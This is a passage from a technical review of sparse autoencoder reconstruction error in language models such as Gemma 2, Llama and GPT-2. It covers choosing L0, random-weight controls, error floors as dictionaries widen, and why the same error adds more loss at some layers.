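In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two language models, using BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, the measure rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers that used a few latents to detect concepts also worked best at about that L0. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the measure was lowest at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK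 SAEs and closer to 250 or 300 for JumpReLU SAEs.

Layers 5 and 12 of Gemma 2 2B therefore show no sign of a large increase in active features, although one is a fifth of the way through the network and the other is near the middle. The evidence is weak, because at layer 5 the measure is nearly flat over a wide range of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the measure better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding an exact optimum. They tested only a few layers because a full sweep at every layer would have taken too much compute. The right L0 also depends on width, since a narrow dictionary has no latents for some of the active features. In their artificial data, the right L0 fell from 11 to 7.6 when they halved the dictionary to 25 latents.

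They also found that when they trained JumpReLU SAEs on the artificial data, L0 stayed close to the correct value over a wide range of penalties. If the same holds for language models, training one JumpReLU SAE per layer on normalised activations would give a rough estimate of the right L0 at every depth, which might reduce the compute needed to compare layers.

Most SAEs in the suites have an L0 far below the estimate of near 200. At such a low L0, an SAE can reduce its error by merging features that often occur together, so a layer with strongly correlated features could look easy to reconstruct even if it has as many active features as its neighbours.

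### How many features a layer uses in total

Another approach counts the features that a layer uses over a whole body of text. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, start from each latent's share of the total activation and take the exponential of the entropy, as in the effective-rank formula:

$$p_i=\frac{\sum_x f_i(x)}{\sum_j\sum_x f_j(x)},\qquad F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

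If 1,000 latents have equal shares, $F$ is 1,000. Latents that fire rarely or weakly add little to it.

They applied this to the Pythia-70M SAEs from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The effective feature count grows in the early layers, shrinks through the middle, grows again and then falls. It peaks at 5,600 in the MLP of layer 1, the second of six, where about 21,000 latents fire. (The paper also gives this peak as 10,000, so the exact figure is uncertain.) The count is highest for MLP outputs, followed by the residual stream and then attention outputs.

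Bereska and colleagues compare this profile to the early peak in intrinsic dimension. It also resembles the residual reconstruction errors that Lawson and colleagues found in the same model, which rise, dip and rise again. But with only six layers to compare, such a match could easily be a coincidence.

The number of live latents could also explain part of the profile. In these MLP SAEs, the share of live latents is also highest at layer 1 and dips at layer 3. A dead latent adds nothing to $F$, so a layer with more dead latents tends to have a lower count even if the model represents as many features there.

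A larger effective count also doesn't necessarily make reconstruction at a fixed L0 harder, because the budget argument depends on how many features are active at once. In the first data set of the table above, $F$ is 1,000 if all the directions are used equally, but a single active latent reconstructs every point.

*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) counts active units without an SAE, in language models trained so that few internal units are active on each token. The first two layers have the fewest active units, and the average count has a pronounced hump across the first half of the network. This is consistent with an early rise in the amount of content to reconstruct. But a high count doesn't reliably indicate high SAE error, because the very first tokens of a passage activate far more units than later ones, yet SAEs reconstructed those first tokens almost perfectly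 in Gemma 2 9B.

### The same SAEs on random weights

If the features a model has learned determine how hard its layers are to reconstruct, the error profile should change when its weights are random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained residual TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on each model and on several altered versions:

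- the model's initial weights, before any training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance, either including the embeddings or leaving them intact;
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the input no longer carries any information about the text.

Reconstruction error tends to fall with depth in both the trained models and those with random weights, so the decline doesn't require learning in these Pythia models. Explained variance is also broadly similar between the trained and random models. Models with replaced weights match the trained models more closely than models with initial weights do. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because the replacement preserves the scale of each weight matrix, which affects how activations grow through the network.

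With noise as input, the error tends to rise with depth and explained variance is often far lower, even though the weights are the trained ones. The structure of the text therefore matters a great deal. A simple calculation shows how it could survive random layers. If an activation is $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of feature strengths and the columns of $D$ are their directions, multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

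$$Wx=(WD)\,z .$$

The directions change, but $z$ stays exactly as sparse. Heap and colleagues also passed word vectors through a small random network with a ReLU and found that SAEs could then reconstruct them with fewer or weaker activations, so random layers may make some inputs easier to reconstruct.

Other parts of the profile do depend on training. Heap and colleagues took the examples that most activate each latent and measured how widely its activation is spread across different tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, while latents in random models tend to respond to just one or a few tokens at every depth. So latents become more abstract with depth in trained models, even though total error doesn't reflect this.

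A model with random weights predicts text so badly that splicing in an SAE makes no meaningful difference to its loss. So we can't tell from this experiment how much of the rise in added loss would occur without learning.

The control also counts against the idea that intrinsic dimension determines error. Cheng and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension peaks between about layers 7 and 20 of Pythia-6.9B, but has no peak before training. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs at every fourth layer of the same model, both trained and untrained. Error falls with depth in both, whereas the trained model should be distinctly harder to reconstruct in the middle if dimension were the main cause of error.

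Training gives the middle layers of Pythia-160M massive activations along one dominant direction. That direction is easy to reconstruct, so it could hide a real increase in the difficulty of reconstructing the rest of the activations. Comparing trained and random models on the error outside that direction would be a better test.

### Does error follow the peak?

If the peak in intrinsic dimension caused reconstruction error, the error should be highest between a fifth and two thirds of the way through most networks and then fall. Results from the suites only partly match this prediction.

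| Model | Change in reconstruction error with depth | Match with a middle peak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Rises through most of the network, falls in the last two layers | Peak comes too late |
| Gemma 2 2B | Low at the start, nearly level from layer 5 to 21, highest near the end | No |
| Gemma 2 9B, outside the dominant direction | 0.236 at layer 9, 0.282 at layer 21, 0.263 at layer 35 | Yes |
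| Gemma 3 1B, outside the dominant direction | 0.130 at layer 7, 0.274 at layer 13, 0.273 at layer 22 | Only the rise |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Falls slightly from layer 7 to layer 23 | Only the fall |
| SmolLM2-135M | Lowest at layer 11 of 30, highest at the end | No |

Some of the mismatches may come from how error is measured. SmolLM2's good scores in the middle could come from massive activations, and Llama's slight improvement from a larger average activation. The two rows that leave out the dominant direction better support the idea that middle layers hold more to reconstruct, because in both the middle layer is harder to reconstruct than the early one. In Gemma 3 1B, though, the error stays just as high at layer 22.

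*Less is Enough* (2026), a paper on using SAEs to generate training data, also reports that later layers were easier to fit. With the same dictionary capacity, the SAE at layer 8 ended training with a higher loss than those at layers 16 and 24. The paper attributes this to early activations being less compressible. If context accumulated steadily across layers, later activations would be less compressible instead.

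Having more to reconstruct is a plausible reason why error rises over the first part of some networks. But if the number of active features peaks in the middle layers, as intrinsic dimension does in most of the models tested, it can't explain why Gemma 2 2B is hardest to reconstruct near the end. A middle peak also can't explain added loss, which keeps rising in the later layers of all three main suites. The missing measurement is the right L0 at every layer of one model, using the same width and text. If the right L0 rose from the early to the middle layers, and error at a fixed L0 rose with it, the budget argument would have direct support.

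## The error that wider dictionaries leave

A wider dictionary should help if a layer is hard to reconstruct only because it contains more features. It won't help much if part of the activation has a structure that a few fixed directions can't reproduce. Evidence mostly from Gemma 2 suggests that much of the error at middle layers would remain after any practical increase in width, and that the remaining error differs between layers. Researchers have estimated this remaining error for only six layers.

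### A floor or a shallow slope

Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4's reconstruction error falls with the width $M$ as a power law, and that the fit improves with an added constant:

$$E(M)=A\,M^{-\alpha}+B .$$

The floor $B$ is the error that would remain at any width. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the rest of the error shrinks as width increases. Both depend on L0.

Extra latents can do little to reduce a layer's reconstruction error, either because much of the error would remain at any dictionary width or because the error falls slowly as the dictionary widens. These two causes can be hard to tell apart, as two hypothetical layers show.

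| Latents | Error with a floor of 0.20 and $\alpha=0.32$ | Error with no floor and $\alpha=0.085$ |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.251 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.226 | 0.211 |
| 67 million | 0.207 | 0.148 |

The two layers have equal error at the first two widths, which are the only ones Gemma Scope offers at most layers of the 9B model. At 67 million latents, the first of the two layers has 40% more error than the second. Adding more latents would keep reducing the second layer's error, but would take much more compute. Reducing the first layer's error would instead require a higher L0 or a different kind of autoencoder.

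### Splitting the error at layer 20

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, near the middle of the network, where Gemma Scope has seven widths from 16,384 to about a million. At each width they took the SAE with an L0 closest to 60. The fitted curve is

$$\text{FVU}(M)=0.186+2.708\,M^{-0.317}.$$

Making the dictionary nine times as wide halves the second term. If the trend continued, even an unlimited dictionary would leave 18.6% of the variance unexplained.

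Engels and colleagues then tried to predict the error vector $e(x)=x-\hat x$ from the activation itself. They used linear regression to find the matrix $b$ (and a constant, omitted here) that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\|b\,x-e(x)\|_2^2 ,$$

fitting it on 150,000 activations and testing it on another 97,000. The part of the error that the matrix predicts is the linear error. The rest is the nonlinear error, and its size is the FVU that remains when $\hat x+b\,x$ replaces $\hat x$ as the reconstruction.

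A missing feature produces linear error. Suppose all features have perpendicular directions and the SAE has no latent for one of them. The error on every token is then the part of $x$ along that direction, which a matrix can compute exactly. A latent that narrowly misses its threshold causes a different kind of error, one that jumps as $x$ changes, and no matrix can follow the jump. (Shrinkage would also count as linear error, but the predicted error has a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so the matrix does more than undo shrinkage.)

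At layer 20, the nonlinear error stays near 0.122 at every width, so only the linear error can shrink as the dictionary grows. Engels and colleagues attribute the part that shrinks to features that the smaller SAEs haven't learned. The table applies their two fits to several widths.

| Latents | Absent features | Lasting linear error | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
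| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.251 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.186 |

About two thirds of the error floor is nonlinear error, and the other third is linear error that extra width doesn't remove. Engels and colleagues suggest that this linear error comes from a dense component of the activations, spread over too many directions for a sparse code to capture. A small linear channel beside the SAE might recover some of it. They think the nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes the SAE makes with features it has already learned.

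Two further tests support the distinction between linear and nonlinear error. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error for individual tokens shrinks as the SAE gets wider, while the nonlinear error mostly stays the same. In the second test, a new SAE trained on the nonlinear error from the 16,384-latent SAE left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These gaps are small, and because the new SAE could explain 41% of the nonlinear error, that error may contain some features that the first SAE missed.

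### How firm the floor is

Some of the error floor could come from the encoder, which may pick the wrong latents even when the dictionary contains the right ones. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept each dictionary and its L0 but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that adds latents one at a time. The nonlinear error fell only slightly, from 0.122 to 0.117.

The total error changed more, and its new fit is $0.136+2.342\,M^{-0.272}$. According to the two curves, the search lowers the error by about 0.01 at the smallest width and 0.03 at the largest, and lowers the floor by 0.05. The floor falls by more than the error does at either width, which shows how much it depends on extrapolation. Most of the lasting linear error disappears, which suggests that it came from the encoder as well as from the activations.

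Uneven training could also have raised the error floor. Gemma Scope's SAEs with about a million latents trained on 16 billion tokens, four times as many as the smallest SAEs. Using Gao and colleagues' convergence results, Zaher and colleagues calculate that the wide SAEs would have needed about 60 billion tokens to be as well trained as the smallest. An undertrained wide SAE has more error than a fully trained one of the same width, so the curve flattens too early.

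The method for separating linear from nonlinear error worked on one kind of artificial data but failed on another. In the first test, Engels and colleagues treated an SAE's reconstructions as the true activations, hid some latents and added noise. The estimated lasting linear error correlated with the noise added to the activations (0.98), and the estimated nonlinear error correlated with the noise added to the reconstructions (0.90). In the second test, they built activations from random directions and hid some features without adding noise. The estimated nonlinear error should have stayed constant, but it varied with the number of hidden features, so missing features can be misclassified as nonlinear error under some conditions.

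### Latents that tile a circle

Some features may need more than one direction. For example, researchers have found that language models represent some cyclic concepts as circles. A feature whose values form a curve or surface is called a feature manifold.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1 SAEs on points from a circle of radius 1. Four latents are enough for exact reconstruction, but SAEs with 8 or 24 reached a lower training loss by using each latent for a different arc of the circle. The loss could keep falling until dozens of latents had been added.

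Most of the possible gain comes from a lower sparsity penalty. With four latents along the axes, reconstructing a point at angle $\theta$ exactly requires activations that add up to $|\cos\theta|+|\sin\theta|$, which averages 1.27. A single latent in the point's direction needs an activation of only 1.

Latents that tile a common manifold aren't available for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues model this as a problem of dividing $M$ latents between features:

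$$\min_{n_1,n_2,\dots}\;\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i n_i=M,$$

where feature $i$ occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and has loss $L_i(n_i)$ when it gets $n_i$ latents. Suppose $p_i$ falls as $i^{-(1+a)}$ and every feature's loss falls as $n_i^{-b}$. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $M$. If $b$ is smaller, it grows only as $M^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$, because common manifolds take a growing share of the latents. In a simulation where only the commonest feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

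Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. Their best counterevidence is that SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension when a manifold's points also varied in distance from the origin, as a feature's strength normally would. Real dictionaries also show little sign of tiling. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a close neighbour pointing almost the same way, and in the SAE the paper examined in detail, the closest of these neighbours were dead.

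The frequency data also look more reassuring than Michaud and colleagues suggest. In several Gemma Scope SAEs, the firing frequency of latents falls with rank as a power law, with exponents between −0.57 and −0.74. They infer that $a$ is about 0.5 to 0.7, but the exponent in their formula is $-(1+a)$. If latents corresponded one to one with features, these slopes would make $a$ negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime.

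### Why curvature can look like a floor

Zaher and colleagues argue that curvature sets a minimum reconstruction error that a wider dictionary cannot remove. A few active latents can span only a flat patch, and a curved surface deviates from that patch in proportion to its curvature and the square of the distance from the point where they touch.

That distance shrinks as latents fill the surface more densely. For the same circle, with evenly spaced latents and only one active at a time, the average squared error is 0.18 with 4 latents, 0.05 with 8 and 0.006 with 24. With unlimited latents and an ideal encoder, it would reach zero. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, an article from the interpretability company Goodfire, likewise finds that a group of latents can reconstruct a curved manifold, although no single latent covers all of it.

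Reducing the error on a high-dimensional surface can take many more latents. If an SAE tiles a $d$-dimensional surface using one latent at a time, its error falls roughly as $M^{-2/d}$, where $M$ is the number of latents, so halving the error takes $2^{d/2}$ times as many. On a curve ($d=1$), that is 1.4 times as many. At the six layers where Zaher and colleagues fitted floors, the intrinsic dimension is between about 15 and 26, which would mean about 180 to 8,000 times as many. Real SAEs combine dozens of latents and should improve faster, but a slow enough decline is hard to distinguish from a floor over Gemma Scope's 64-fold range of widths.

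Zaher and colleagues confirmed with artificial data sets that curvature matters at practical widths. Each data set was a flat surface of 4 to 16 dimensions bent by a chosen amount, and the SAEs had 32 active latents and up to 4,096 in total. The widest SAEs had almost no error on flat surfaces. Across curved surfaces of at least seven dimensions, the amount of bending alone explained 51% of the variation in their error, and dimension alone explained 23%.

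They left out surfaces with fewer dimensions because 32 active latents are enough to represent them. Near any point, describing a $d$-dimensional surface takes $d$ directions for its flat part and up to $d(d+1)/2$ more for how it bends. The total is up to 27 directions for $d=6$ and up to 135 for $d=15$. An SAE with an L0 of 50 has too few active latents for a curved 15-dimensional surface, but one with an L0 of 200 might have enough. So part of an apparent error floor could come from the choice of L0. Nonlinear error also falls as L0 rises in the Gemma SAEs that Engels and colleagues tested.

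### The floor at different depths

Engels and colleagues fitted the full three-way split only at layer 20 of the 9B model, but they also measured how nonlinear error changes with width at layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9 and 31 of the 9B model. Of these, only layer 12, the middle layer of the 2B model, had roughly constant nonlinear error. At the other four, the error fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, though those layers have too few SAEs to be sure. The idea that wider dictionaries don't reduce nonlinear error is therefore best supported in the middle of the network.

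One of their tests does cover every layer of both Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, at an L0 near 50. It uses a linear formula to predict the squared length of the error from the activation. Suppose the error is a sum of missing features with perpendicular directions $d_i$, each either absent or present with a fixed strength $s_i$, so that its strength $w_i$ on a token is 0 or $s_i$. Then

$$\|e\|_2^2=\sum_i w_i^2=\sum_i s_i w_i=\Big(\sum_i s_i d_i\Big)\cdot x ,$$

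and the prediction is perfect. In the real models, it is poor in the first few layers, explains about 80% to 95% of the variation through most of the network with a slight dip in the later middle layers, and gets much worse in the last few. Errors near the two ends may therefore consist less of missing features. But this is indirect evidence, and in the first few layers of the 9B model, the identity of the token predicts the length of the error better than the activation does.

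Zaher and colleagues provide the best comparison of widths across depth. For all 42 layers of the 9B model, they estimated the error at an L0 of 50 for both 16,384 and 131,072 latents. Error rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle, dips later on and jumps at the end. The two widths give roughly parallel curves, so an eightfold increase in latents leaves the middle layers hard. The 2B model has a similar profile. (They divide each token's squared error by its squared length and leave out the most extreme 5% of tokens at either end, which limits the influence of massive activations. Their values aren't comparable with the FVUs above.)

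The middle peak is clearer here than in the default Gemma Scope SAEs, whose L0 varies between layers. The peak is consistent with middle layers having more to reconstruct, but that doesn't explain the jump at the end.

If the fit has no floor, the exponent $\alpha$ also changes with depth. It starts high, drops in the middle layers, rises to about 0.15 roughly five sixths of the way through and falls again at the end. But a floor can make the slope look shallower than it is. At a width where the total error is $E$, the apparent exponent is

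$$\alpha_{\text{apparent}}=\alpha\left(1-\frac{B}{E}\right).$$

Fits to the three layers of the 2B model with enough widths to estimate a floor suggest that this happens. Their exponents range from 0.12 to 0.23 when the fit has no floor, and from 0.38 to 0.40 when it includes one. With an exponent of 0.39, the formula implies that the floor makes up about 40% of the error at the layer that gains most from width and about 70% at the layer that gains least. The layers would then differ mainly in their floors, and wider dictionaries would increase the relative gap between their errors.

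In both models, the layers with higher intrinsic dimension and curvature have higher error floors. With only three layers per model, chance would produce a given order in both models one time in 36. The fitting procedure is also biased towards finding floors, because Zaher and colleagues first discarded widths at which the error began to fall faster, which would be evidence against a floor.

Undertraining could have raised all six error floors, but it doesn't easily explain why they differ, since every layer had the same training budget at a given width. It could explain the differences if some layers converge more slowly than others, as Gao and colleagues found for the early layers of GPT-2 small.

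## Why the same error costs more in some layers

In Gemma 2 9B, two SAEs that explain about the same share of the variance differ fourfold in the loss they add, and Llama-3.1-8B shows a similar gap between layers. Explained variance measures only the error's size relative to the activations, while the added loss also depends on the error's direction and how the remaining layers process it. In GPT-2 small, direction matters but varies too little between layers to explain the whole rise in added loss. Another likely cause is that later blocks keep adding to the residual stream and dilute an early error, while a late error reaches the output at nearly full strength.

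### From an error to a change in loss

Let $e=\hat x-x$ be the error that an SAE introduces at one layer. For small errors, the change in loss is approximately

$$\Delta \approx g^\top e+\tfrac12\,e^\top H e ,$$

where $g$ contains the first derivatives of the loss with respect to the activation and $H$ the second derivatives. (The SAE replaces the activation at every token, so strictly $e$ collects the errors at all positions.)

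If the model's probabilities match how often each token really comes next, the first term averages to zero over the possible next tokens. What remains is the KL divergence between the original and the altered predictions:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^\top F e\big],\qquad F=J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J .$$

Here $p$ is the list of next-token probabilities. The matrix $J$ describes how the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities, respond to a small change in the activation. At the two matched layers of Gemma 2 9B, the KL divergence and the added loss agree to within 0.01, so dropping the first term introduces little error there.

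Now write the error as $e=r\,\|x\|\,u$, where $r$ is its length relative to the activation and $u$ is a direction of length 1:

$$\Delta\approx\tfrac12\;r^2\;\|x\|^2\,u^\top F\,u .$$

Explained variance depends on $r^2$, apart from its treatment of the mean. It contains nothing about $u$ or $F$.

The difference is easy to see in a model with two-dimensional activations and two possible next tokens. Each coordinate has variance 1, and the two logits differ by $2x_1+0.2x_2$. Every SAE below has a squared error of 0.25, so each explains 87.5% of the variance. When the two tokens are equally likely, the added loss is about $\tfrac18(2e_1+0.2e_2)^2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the reconstruction errors in the two coordinates.

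| Error $(e_1,e_2)$ | Explained variance | Added loss | Added loss if the logits respond twice as strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| (0.354, 0.354) | 0.875 | 0.076 | 0.303 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.875 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The direction of the error changes the added loss a hundredfold, and doubling the logits' response quadruples that loss. The approximation becomes less accurate as the effect grows. The exact values in the first row are 0.120 and 0.434.

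Two reconstructions with the same error and the same L0 can still differ in what they preserve. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can share a decoder, have one active latent per example and have equal squared error, while each preserves some quantity better than the other does.

The size of the error still matters a lot in practice. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) replaces a layer's representations with simple approximations and compares the relative error with the change in the model's predictions. The rank correlation between the two often exceeds 0.7 in larger models, but it tends to be weaker in intermediate layers. These approximations aren't SAEs, so the correlation is only a rough guide to how SAE errors behave.

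### SAE errors and random errors of equal size

Comparing an SAE's error with a random error of the same length at the same layer isolates the effect of the error's direction. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, made this comparison for Bloom's GPT-2 small suite on 2 million tokens. At every layer, the SAE's error changed the model's predictions much more than the random error did. The KL divergence it caused was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large, depending on the layer, and the added loss showed a similar gap.

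Shrinkage wasn't the cause. Rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect. Rescaling the reconstruction to the original activation's length slightly increased its KL divergence.

Another possible explanation was that SAE errors at neighbouring tokens reinforce one another, whereas random errors tend to cancel. To test this, Gurnee altered only the 32nd token in each passage. The total effect was smaller, but the SAE error still had more than twice the effect of a random one on the prediction at that token. The same was true at the next token, except at layer 11.

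Gurnee's ratio is the KL divergence caused by an SAE's error divided by the KL divergence caused by a random error of equal length. The ratio varies only about twofold between layers, so the direction of the error, measured this way, can change a comparison of two layers by at most about a factor of two. In Bloom's table, the loss added at layer 11 is several times the loss added at layer 1. Most of that difference must come from the size of the errors and from how strongly the layers after each one respond to any disturbance.

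A reader of the post argued that the high ratio might even be a good sign. Later layers may respond to particular feature directions and filter out small values along them as noise. A random error is spread over thousands of these directions, so most of it is filtered out, while an SAE that has learned the right directions concentrates its error on a few of them. Gurnee replied that this theory predicts a consistently large effect. But at layer 6, some reconstructions of individual tokens were about as harmful as the average random error, and others were far worse.

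### A fairer kind of random error

Gurnee also suspected that the random-noise baseline made SAE errors look worse than they were. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model may ignore directions in which they hardly vary. If it uses only 500 of 1,000 dimensions, random noise puts half its squared length in the other 500, where it has no effect. An SAE error of the same size confined to the 500 used dimensions would look twice as harmful for that reason alone.

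*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) tested two baselines that reflect how real activations are distributed. One is the difference between two random vectors drawn with the mean and covariance of the activations, and the other is the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the text. Neither difference is calculated from the activation being altered. An earlier baseline moved that activation towards another one, which also removes part of its original content and so exaggerates the effect.

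The new baselines produced KL divergences much closer to those of the SAEs, and nearly equal at layer 6. At that layer, SAE errors are therefore not unusually harmful compared with other errors in the directions along which activations vary. The match still differed considerably from layer to layer, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. Their result weakens the claim that SAE errors are pathological, but it does not settle whether the direction of those errors becomes more harmful with depth.

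They also varied the length of the error at layer 6. The KL divergence typically stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly, which suggests the quadratic formula is only a local approximation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) finds that artificial activations built from SAE latents lack the flat region that surrounds real ones. A reconstruction may therefore make the model more sensitive to further errors, which would matter when several layers have SAEs at once.

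### SAEs trained on the model's output

If direction matters, training can try to choose harmless errors. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the reconstruction term of the training loss with the change in the model's predictions:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{e2e}}=\mathrm{KL}(\hat y,y)+\phi\,\|f(x)\|_1 .$$

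Here $y$ is the prediction without the SAE, $\hat y$ is the prediction with it, and $\phi$ sets the sparsity penalty. The model's weights stay fixed. A second version adds a squared-error term to the loss for all later layers, which makes the SAE less likely to reach the right prediction through a different computation.

They trained both versions and ordinary SAEs on the residual stream entering blocks 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small. All the dictionaries started with 46,080 latents.

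| Layer | Ordinary SAE | End-to-end SAE | End-to-end SAE with later-layer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 at L0 18; 0.016 at L0 74 | 0.043 at L0 19; 0.020 at L0 33 | 0.039 at L0 18; 0.015 at L0 36 |
| 6 | 0.228 at L0 43; 0.144 at L0 69 | 0.099 at L0 40; 0.145 at L0 28 | 0.124 at L0 37 |
| 10 | 0.202 at L0 75; 0.122 at L0 163 | 0.131 at L0 62 | 0.144 at L0 70 |

The figure before each L0 is the added loss. End-to-end training cuts the added loss by more than half at layers 2 and 6, with a similar L0, and by about a third at layer 10, with a somewhat lower L0.

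SAEs still add more loss in later layers when they are trained on how their errors affect the model's output. Ordinary SAEs with an L0 of about 70 to 75 add 0.016, 0.144 and 0.202 to the loss at layers 2, 6 and 10. End-to-end SAEs whose training also includes later-layer errors, with almost the same L0, add 0.015 at layer 2 and 0.124 at layer 6. The plain end-to-end SAE adds more loss at layer 10 than at layer 6, even though its L0 rises from 40 to 62. Later layers therefore need more active latents for the same quality of prediction, even with end-to-end training.

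Reconstruction, by contrast, gets much worse. Among the SAEs with similar added loss, the ordinary ones return vectors with 98%, 92% and 91% of the input's length at layers 2, 6 and 10 (excluding the first token). The plain end-to-end SAEs return 67%, 31% and 15%. At layer 10, the output is so short that the squared error must average at least 72% of the input's squared length. Braun and colleagues point to the normalisation before each later block, which can restore the length. Shrinking the stream also makes the outputs that later blocks add to it relatively larger, but only two blocks remain after layer 10.

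Length accounts for only part of the lost variance. At layer 10, the direction of greatest variance mainly reflects the outlier at the first token. When Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's value along this direction at other positions with a value from a different passage, the KL divergence was only 0.01, less than for any other of the top 30 principal directions. The ordinary SAE reconstructs this direction faithfully, while the SAE trained with later-layer errors hardly tracks it after the first token. The ordinary SAE's dictionary contains a cluster of 593 latents that point away from the direction, compared with two in the corresponding region of the other SAE's dictionary. Reconstructing the direction raises the ordinary SAE's explained variance, even though the model barely uses it after the first token.

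### What a short finetune can correct

Full end-to-end training took two to three and a half times as long. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs normally and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{finetune}}=\tfrac12\big(\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\text{squared error}}{\text{KL}} .$$

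Training recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch and treats it as a constant, so the two terms keep equal weight. This training removed 20% to 50% of the added loss. In Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, but did worse at an L0 of 20.

A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the gain from finetuning all of them. Other small corrections also helped on their own but added little after the finetune, so they probably fix the same fault as the finetune. Lower loss didn't reliably make the latents more useful, since SAEBench scores rose on some tasks and fell on others.

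McDougall and colleagues later applied a version of this finetune to a few Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. A comparison of added loss across that suite should leave those SAEs out, because a difference caused by training could look like an effect of depth.

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) compared layers by keeping the SAE fixed and training small low-rank changes to the model layers after it. For Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of added loss that these changes removed was highest at layer 9 but varied little with depth. If the easily corrected part of the error had caused added loss to rise with depth, correcting it should have removed a distinctly larger share for SAEs at later layers.

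Adapting only the layer immediately after the SAE achieved 88% of the reduction from adapting all the layers after it. So a model trained to compensate for the error can do much of that within one layer, but this result doesn't show how much an unmodified model compensates.

### Do early errors grow or fade?

A reconstruction error in an early layer passes through many more blocks than one in a late layer. Each block could increase the error by computing something wrong from it, or reduce it by restoring missing information from what remains. An error at the last layer passes through only the final normalisation and the map to the logits, so there is little left to amplify or correct it, and any part of it in a direction that the map uses changes the prediction directly.

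In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss that SAE errors add per unit of unexplained variance is about four times as high at layer 23 as at layer 7. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) assumes, in its model of numerical errors, that a disturbance of a given relative size changes the logits by the same amount whichever hidden layer it enters. SAE errors don't fit that assumption, but numerical errors may, because they don't necessarily point in the directions that SAEs miss.

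Later blocks may correct some of the error an SAE introduces. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests that residual connections lead models to build redundant paths, so later blocks can compensate when one path is damaged. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) compares the direction of each block's output with that of the residual stream it is added to, and finds that around the middle of the network, blocks switch from erasing existing features to strengthening them. If blocks treat SAE errors the same way, they might erase an early error but are more likely to strengthen a late one.

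Even if later blocks did not respond to an error, it would shrink relative to the residual stream, because the stream grows with depth while the error keeps its absolute size. In Gemma 2 9B, activations are 3.6 times as long at layer 31 as at layer 9, so an error that made up 20% of the squared length at layer 9 would make up only about 1.6% at layer 31.

In that model's two matched SAEs, the squared error at layer 31 is 8.2 times that at layer 9 in raw units. If the layer 9 error crossed the 22 blocks in between unchanged, and its direction were equally harmful, it would add roughly an eighth as much loss as the layer 31 error. It actually adds about a quarter as much, though because of rounding the true figure could be anywhere from a sixth to a third. So the early error probably grows on the way or points in more harmful directions, but not enough to overcome the dilution.

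Models also differ in how they handle disturbances. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, added typos and similar noise to text and measured how far each layer's average activation turned away from its normal direction:

$$\text{divergence}(\ell)=1-\cos\big(\bar x_{\ell}^{\text{clean}},\,\bar x_{\ell}^{\text{noisy}}\big).$$

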